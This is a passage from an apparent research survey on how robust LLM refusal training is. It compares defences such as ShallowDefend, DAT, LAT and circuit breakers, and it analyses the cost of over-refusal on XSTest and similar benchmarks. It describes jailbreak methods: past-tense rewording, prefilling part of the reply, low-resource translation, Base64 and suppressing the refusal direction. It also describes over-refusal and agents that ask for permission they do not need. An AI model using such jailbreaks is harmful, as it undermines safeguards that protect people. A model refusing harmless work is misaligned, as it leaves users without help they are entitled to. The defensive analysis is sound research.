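*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite lesson to Qi and colleagues. If the first tokens largely determine the rest of a reply, a developer can train the model to use them to decide properly whether to comply. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. In the simpler version, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the decision at the end of a conversation is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. Each training conversation was based on a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so no judge has to read the reply.

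The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on multi-turn attacks and compared their method with others using the same data. X-Boundary, like circuit breakers, trains the model's activations. The table gives the average share of safe replies across five test sets, then the share on the hardest of them, which contains jailbreaks written by human testers.

| Training | Llama: average | Llama: human attacks | Qwen3: average | Qwen3: human attacks |
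|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.9% | 38.0% | 46.1% | 22.3% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 55.1% | 59.9% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 80.2% | 53.6% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 64.6% | 27.4% |
| ShallowDefend, simple reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 93.4% | 75.2% |
| ShallowDefend, reward from a judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 87.6% | 63.1% |

The human attacks are the better test of transfer, because the training conversations came from automated methods. Llama trained with X-Boundary responded safely to 97.9% of attacks like those used in training, but to only 52.0% of the human attacks. ShallowDefend did better but still failed on a quarter to two-fifths of the human attacks. All the attacks were static.

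Ma and colleagues also tested whether the written decision controls the reply. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", even an untrained model gave only safe replies. When they forced it to be "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. Training helped less when a forced refusal was followed by the start of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model often recovered if that start was short, but the trained Qwen3 model did little better than the untrained one.

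An early decision can thus protect a model against users who control only their own messages, but much less against someone who can write part of the model's reply.

### Past tense and translation

Refusal training can fail to transfer even when a request is only slightly reworded. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% against GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 23% to 98% against the adversarially trained R2D2 model. The reasoning model o1-preview was also vulnerable, with the rate rising from 2% to 78%.

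These figures depend on the judge; with a second judge, they were 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2. Some questions about the past also have legitimate answers, and the o1 models often gave general information of little use to an attacker. But the gap between the two tenses is too large for judge error to explain.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of such requests mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack success rate on new requests fell from 74% to 0%. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. But the test did not include harmless questions about history, so the model may have learned to refuse past-tense questions even when they are harmless.

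Refusals seem to transfer better between languages than between tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which preference training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest, but did not test, that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses. Transfer between languages is also unreliable, as Hu and colleagues found with Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B.

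In 2025, OpenAI found that past-tense requests jailbroke GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more consistently than they did reasoning models. o3 resisted them best, though it failed on a few translations into languages with little training data. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes resisted such translations, apparently because the models could not interpret them. This resistance could disappear as a model learns the language, just as GPT-4 became vulnerable to Base64 prompts once it could decode them.

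Newer models resist reworded prompts far better, but the gains do not always carry over to the next version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that single attempts at persuasive rewording succeeded 3.00% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, these single attempts worked almost as often as a search that adapted to the model's replies (8.75%).

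*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* goes too far in arguing that reinforcement learning is unlikely to protect against unfamiliar attacks because it only makes existing refusals more likely. A model that already refuses plain requests could learn to extend its refusals to many new wordings, and GPT-5.6 resisted most strong injections even in a domain that OpenAI had kept out of training. Attacks that rephrase requests in the past tense show that this transfer isn't automatic, but they don't rule it out.

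### How each kind of training does on the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the main families of methods. "Unknown" means the main studies of a method do not settle the question.

| Training | Persistence | Redundancy | Transfer | Sensitivity to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, RLHF and DPO | Poor without recovery examples | Poor: removing one direction disables refusal | Unreliable across tenses and languages | Doubtful: Claude v1.3 refused a harmless role play |
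| Reasoning | Mixed: ShallowDefend helped Llama more than Qwen3 | Unknown | Better, but o1 failed on the past tense | Fairly good for TARS on questions that only sound harmful |
| Adversarial training | Good for LAT, poor for DAT | Poor for LAT | Good near the training attacks; R2D2 failed on the past tense | Unknown |
| Self-play | Unknown | Unknown | Good for injections, weak for multi-turn jailbreaks | Good for Self-RedTeam with reasoning |
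| Training on activations | Varies by method and model | Good for DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment on most models tested | Uneven, especially for circuit breakers | Unknown |
| Consistency training | Good for ACT after supplied reasoning | Poor for ACT on two Qwen models | Good for jailbreaks, poor for adaptive injections | Better for ACT than for BCT on Gemini |

No family does well on all four. DeepRefusal has one of the best records on Llama-3-8B, but it transferred much less well to CodeAttack on Mistral-7B, so even its results depend on the starting model.

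The tests of transfer and sensitivity to harm matter most for a company that keeps its weights private and does not let users write part of the reply. Redundancy matters most for open-weight models, whose users can edit the activations, but it also matters for private models because many jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction.

### Whether internal separation shows understanding

Researchers often take it as a sign of depth that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The difference can come from something else, however. Suppose that a feature has these average values:

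| | Plain style | Jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 2 | 7 |
| Harmful request | 3 | 8 |

Comparing plain harmless requests with harmful jailbreaks gives a gap of 6 points, but 5 of them come from the change in style and only 1 from the change in harm. Kim and colleagues' comparison of GCG prompts with ordinary questions also changes style and harm together, so it has this weakness. A better test needs all four combinations of style and harm, including harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

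The classifier in Any-Depth Alignment is stronger evidence. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained it once and tested it on other test sets, where it caught nearly all harmful replies and flagged only 0.4% of XSTest questions, so it was not just reacting to alarming words in the prompt. It could still have relied partly on style, because the long harmful replies in the main test all came from one deliberately misaligned model.

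Even a perfect classifier would show only that a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text, not that its behaviour reliably depends on the difference. In one DeepSeek model, the classifier caught almost every harmful reply, yet the model often failed to refuse when the team inserted the start-of-turn tokens. Distinguishing harmful text internally is therefore not enough to make a model robust.

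Changing the activations tests cause more directly. When Yu and colleagues restored the refusal component, jailbreaks almost stopped working, so that component affects whether the model refuses. But a feature can control refusal without representing harm, since adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. To show that training taught a model to recognise harm, researchers would need to find a feature that follows harm across all four groups. Removing that feature would also have to make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just less likely to refuse.

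## How much robustness costs in refusals of harmless requests

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, the best possible score. The judge returns 0 for each refusal, so the result is the same for any attacks and any number of attempts. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe". Other safety scores have the same flaw. For example, the main score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is the share of replies that contain nothing the company's policies forbid, and the same program would get 100%.

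A robustness result means little without the model's compliance rate, the share of harmless test requests that it answers. That rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers choose.

### Three sets of harmless requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote the 250 harmless questions in XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten types that a model might mistakenly refuse. One type uses a violent word in an innocent sense, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" Others ask for definitions or ask about historical events. XSTest also has 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, which help identify models that answer everything. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model refuses harmless questions because they contain alarming words. Its questions are short, in English and free of jailbreak formats, so a model could answer all the harmless ones and still refuse every harmless role-play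 request. Developers can also easily train a model to handle these question patterns.

OR-Bench is much larger because Cui, Chiang and colleagues used language models to write it. The models wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote them to be safe to answer but sound harmful. A panel of models removed any that still seemed harmful. This left about 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests. Because models did the filtering, a careful person might also refuse some of the "harmless" prompts. Refusal rates on the hard subset are high by design and depend on which models the team used to select it.

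Jiang, Rao and colleagues built WildJailbreak by collecting jailbreak tactics from real conversations and having language models apply them to harmful and harmless requests. The 210 harmless prompts in its test set can show whether a model has learned to refuse the jailbreak format whatever the request, which XSTest and OR-Bench cannot. But few people use jailbreak tactics for harmless requests, so a poor score may matter less to ordinary users than it seems. A model trained on other WildJailbreak prompts also has an advantage on the test.

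None of the three covers agents that use tools. An agent can be unhelpful without refusing, for instance by asking for permission it doesn't need. OpenAI classifies this as a way of avoiding the task in its card for GPT-5.6.

### Comparing methods at equal compliance

Most training methods have a setting that changes how often a model refuses, such as the weight given to harmless data. Researchers can plot a trade-off curve by training a model at several settings and measuring its robustness and its compliance with harmless requests at each one. Kim and colleagues did this for TARS by changing the share of harmful prompts. One method is better than another if its models resist more attacks at the same compliance rate.

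A method can lower the attack success rate (ASR) simply by refusing more requests. If a model complies with 90% of harmless requests and single attacks on it succeed 40% of the time, refusing half of all requests at random reduces compliance to 45% and the ASR to 20% without changing the model. In general, refusing a random share $q$ of requests multiplies both rates by $1-q$. A training method is useful only if it lowers the ASR by more than random refusal would at the same compliance rate.

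Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, who developed distributional adversarial training (DAT), drew curves of robustness against compliance with harmless requests for Llama-3-8B. They varied the weight of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original on ordinary prompts, and the number of steps in the search for attacks. DAT resisted inpainting attacks better than continuous adversarial training (CAT) and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared. A DAT model tuned to comply almost as often as the original was still about as robust as the earlier methods. However, the curves cover only inpainting, the attack most similar to DAT's training data.

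Two DAT models from the same study show how much the setting can matter. The main one complied with 46.4% of XSTest questions, and inpainting attacks succeeded on 32% of behaviours. The other complied with about 40%, and the attacks succeeded on 22%. Researchers who compared only the second model with a rival that complied with 46% might credit DAT with ten points of robustness that came from refusing more.

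On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT complied with 46.4% of XSTest questions and MixAT with 38.8%. DAT was also more robust, so it did better on both measures, and comparing the two doesn't require a curve of robustness against compliance. CAT complied with 54.4% but was far less robust than DAT. Without curves for CAT and DAT, it is unclear which would be more robust at the same compliance rate.

### Two sets of figures for one model

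Two 2026 studies measured compliance on Llama-3-8B. The ordinary requests in the last column come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Recovery training teaches a model to break off a harmful reply and refuse.

| Training | XSTest, DAT study | XSTest, fail-closed study | Ordinary requests, fail-closed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0% | 98% | 98.9% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 18% | 85.0% |
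| LAT | 44.4% | 60% | 97.8% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 45.6% | – | – |
| Diffusion prompts, no search | 53.6% | – | – |
| DAT | 46.4% | – | – |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2% | – | – |
| Recovery training | – | 26% | 96.8% |
| DeepRefusal | – | 70% | 96.5% |
| Fail-closed | – | 92% | 98.3% |

In the DAT study, CAT, latent adversarial training (LAT), MixAT and DAT each reduced compliance with harmless requests by about 20 points. In the fail-closed study, by Coalson and Hong, the reductions ranged from 6 to 80 points.

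The studies disagree even about how often the original model answers harmless questions, and neither explains why. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues' scores are all multiples of 1/250, which suggests they used every harmless XSTest question. Coalson and Hong used 50. The smaller sample can't explain the gap, because a model that complied 66% of the time would answer at least 49 of 50 random questions only about once in 40 million samples.

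The scoring is a more likely cause. Coalson and Hong counted a reply as compliant if it contained no typical refusal phrase, so a half-answer or an unusually worded refusal would count as compliant. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues do not say how they identified refusals. A stricter judge, such as one that counted partial refusals as refusals, would produce lower scores. The LAT results are consistent with this, because both studies probably tested the same publicly released LAT model, and it also scored lower in the DAT study.

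CAT is the exception, scoring 28 points higher in the DAT study. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues changed its training, replacing the usual loss on ordinary prompts with a KL penalty and removing the loss thresholds. Coalson and Hong used the official version, so the two CAT scores come from different models. Because of differences like these, DAT's 46% and fail-closed alignment's 92% are not directly comparable.

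### When the test resembles the training data

In the table, circuit breakers appear not to increase refusals of harmless requests, but their training data included XSTest. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues say this makes the comparison with other methods meaningless.

Fail-closed alignment has a milder form of the problem. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest questions and tested on the other 50, so the model had not seen the test questions, but it had probably seen about 20 examples of each of XSTest's ten question patterns. The rival models came from official releases or training code and may not have had similar practice. On Granite-4.1-8B, the fail-closed version complied with all 50 test questions and the original complied with 47. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if the training taught the model to recognise the patterns.

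The figures are also imprecise because the test has only 50 questions. A score of 92% is 46 of the 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. That whole range is well above LAT's 60%, but DeepRefusal's lead over LAT could easily be due to chance.

The paper's headline compliance rate of 88.5% is an average of results on XSTest and on ordinary requests. On XSTest alone, fail-closed alignment averaged 79.6% compliance over the five main models, compared with 92.4% for the original models and 61.2% for LAT, the best of the competing methods. Fail-closed alignment did worst on Llama-2-7B, where compliance fell from 72% to 46%.

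LAT's compliance fell 38 points on XSTest but only about one point on Alpaca's ordinary requests, so most of its extra refusals were of harmless questions that sound dangerous. CAT, by contrast, refused 15% of ordinary requests. How much of CAT's robustness looks like mere refusal depends on which harmless requests researchers use. On XSTest, CAT's compliance fell from 98% to 18%. Refusing enough requests at random to match that drop would have lowered the average ASR from 10.9% to 2.0%, while CAT lowered it to 3.0%. Matching CAT's drop in compliance on ordinary requests would have lowered the average ASR only to 9.4%, so by that measure CAT did much better than random refusal.

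A model can also comply with a request but give an unhelpful reply. After recovery training, Llama-3-8B still complied with 96.8% of ordinary requests, but its conversation quality score fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. High compliance can also mean that the training barely changed the model. Recovery training left Gemma-2-9B with 100% compliance on XSTest, but the model remained almost as easy to attack as before.

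### What OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues describe building over-refusal tests for GPT-5.6, but their paper reports only robustness results. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that it tested general capabilities and over-refusal and found normal capabilities "unaffected". It concludes that the model became better at resisting malicious instructions without refusing legitimate requests by default. The announcement gives no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether over-refusal increased slightly.

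The claim is plausible for prompt injections, because during self-play the defending models earned rewards for finishing their original tasks. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, where the right response is often to refuse.

GPT-5.6 also has safeguards outside the model. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity on Sol than on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A compliance test of the model alone would not measure this effect.

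### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to reduce refusals of harmless requests is to train on harmless prompts that sound harmful, as Kim and colleagues did with TARS. A model trained only on dangerous and everyday requests can tell them apart by tone. Adding these prompts makes tone unreliable, but it prevents only the kinds of mistaken refusal that the prompts cover.

Another remedy is a KL penalty on harmless data. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless requests trains the model to imitate one stored answer to each. The penalty discourages changes to the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, so it constrains the model's behaviour more tightly. When Coalson and Hong raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 on Gemma-2-2B, compliance, averaged over XSTest and ordinary requests, rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average success rate of four attacks rose only from 0.1%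 to 1.8%. Most of the change occurred below a weight of 1.

The penalty works only on the prompts it is applied to. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues applied it to ordinary conversations, and DAT still lost 20 points on XSTest. Coalson and Hong included XSTest questions among the prompts it covered, and their method lost 6 points. The methods differ in other ways, but this suggests that the penalty should cover borderline requests as well as ordinary conversations.

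A KL penalty can also preserve a model's unnecessary refusals. The original Llama-2-7B already refused 28% of the XSTest questions, and the penalty would have trained the new model to keep refusing them. For Llama-2-7B, Coalson and Hong instead used supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B's answers to the XSTest questions. The resulting model complied more often than the KL version in early trials, though still much less often than the original model.

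Changing fewer weights may also help. Coalson and Hong measured average compliance of 94.4% on Gemma-2-9B when they trained small added modules, equal to about 5% of the model's parameters, and 86.1% when they trained the whole model. Robustness was about the same.

OpenAI's safe completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues introduced in 2025, change what the model learns to do with a borderline request. Refusal training makes it choose between a full answer and none, largely by guessing what the user intends. Safe-completion training judges the reply itself. Its reward multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness,

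$$R = s \times h,$$

so a reply must do reasonably well on both.

Suppose someone asks how burglars get past a common type of door lock. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.2$. Detailed instructions are helpful but unsafe, with $s = 0.1$ and $h = 1$. A general account of the lock's weaknesses and how to fix them might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.7$. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so training favours the general account. It gives a homeowner most of what they need, and a burglar posing as a homeowner gets no more. OpenAI reported that the method made models safer and more helpful, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

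Safe completions also make both kinds of test harder to score. A judge that treats every non-refusal as a successful attack will count a safe partial answer as a jailbreak. Keyword matching will count it as full compliance, even if it leaves out what a harmless user needed. An attacker might also be able to combine several partial answers into something dangerous.

### From benchmark rates to real traffic

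How much a rise in refusals matters depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $\Delta h$ the fall in the rate at which the model answers them, and $\Delta f$ the rise in the rate at which it refuses harmless ones. The number of extra harmless requests refused for each harmful answer prevented is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,\Delta f}{b\,\Delta h}.$$

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. New training cuts the share of harmful requests the model answers from 20% to 5%, which prevents 150 harmful answers a day. It also raises the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 3%, so the model refuses 19,980 more of them, or about 133 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they are rude jokes.

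Using an XSTest result directly as $\Delta f$ in this formula would be a serious mistake, because XSTest consists entirely of questions that sound dangerous. If compliance on XSTest falls by 20 points, setting $\Delta f$ to 20% gives about 1,330 refusals per harmful answer prevented. But if only 1% of the service's harmless requests are like those in XSTest, and the rest are unaffected, then $\Delta f$ is 0.2% and the figure is about 13.

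Harmful replies can also be more common in tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI built its test of difficult conversations about sexual content around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. In that test, 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the company's policy. In a simulation based on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% of all turns.

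The formula is also a reason to apply stricter rules only where harmful requests are common. If 10% of requests from some group of users were harmful, a model with the same training would refuse only 1.2 harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Most other users avoid the extra refusals, but people with legitimate reasons for asking sensitive questions may be flagged by mistake and refused more often.
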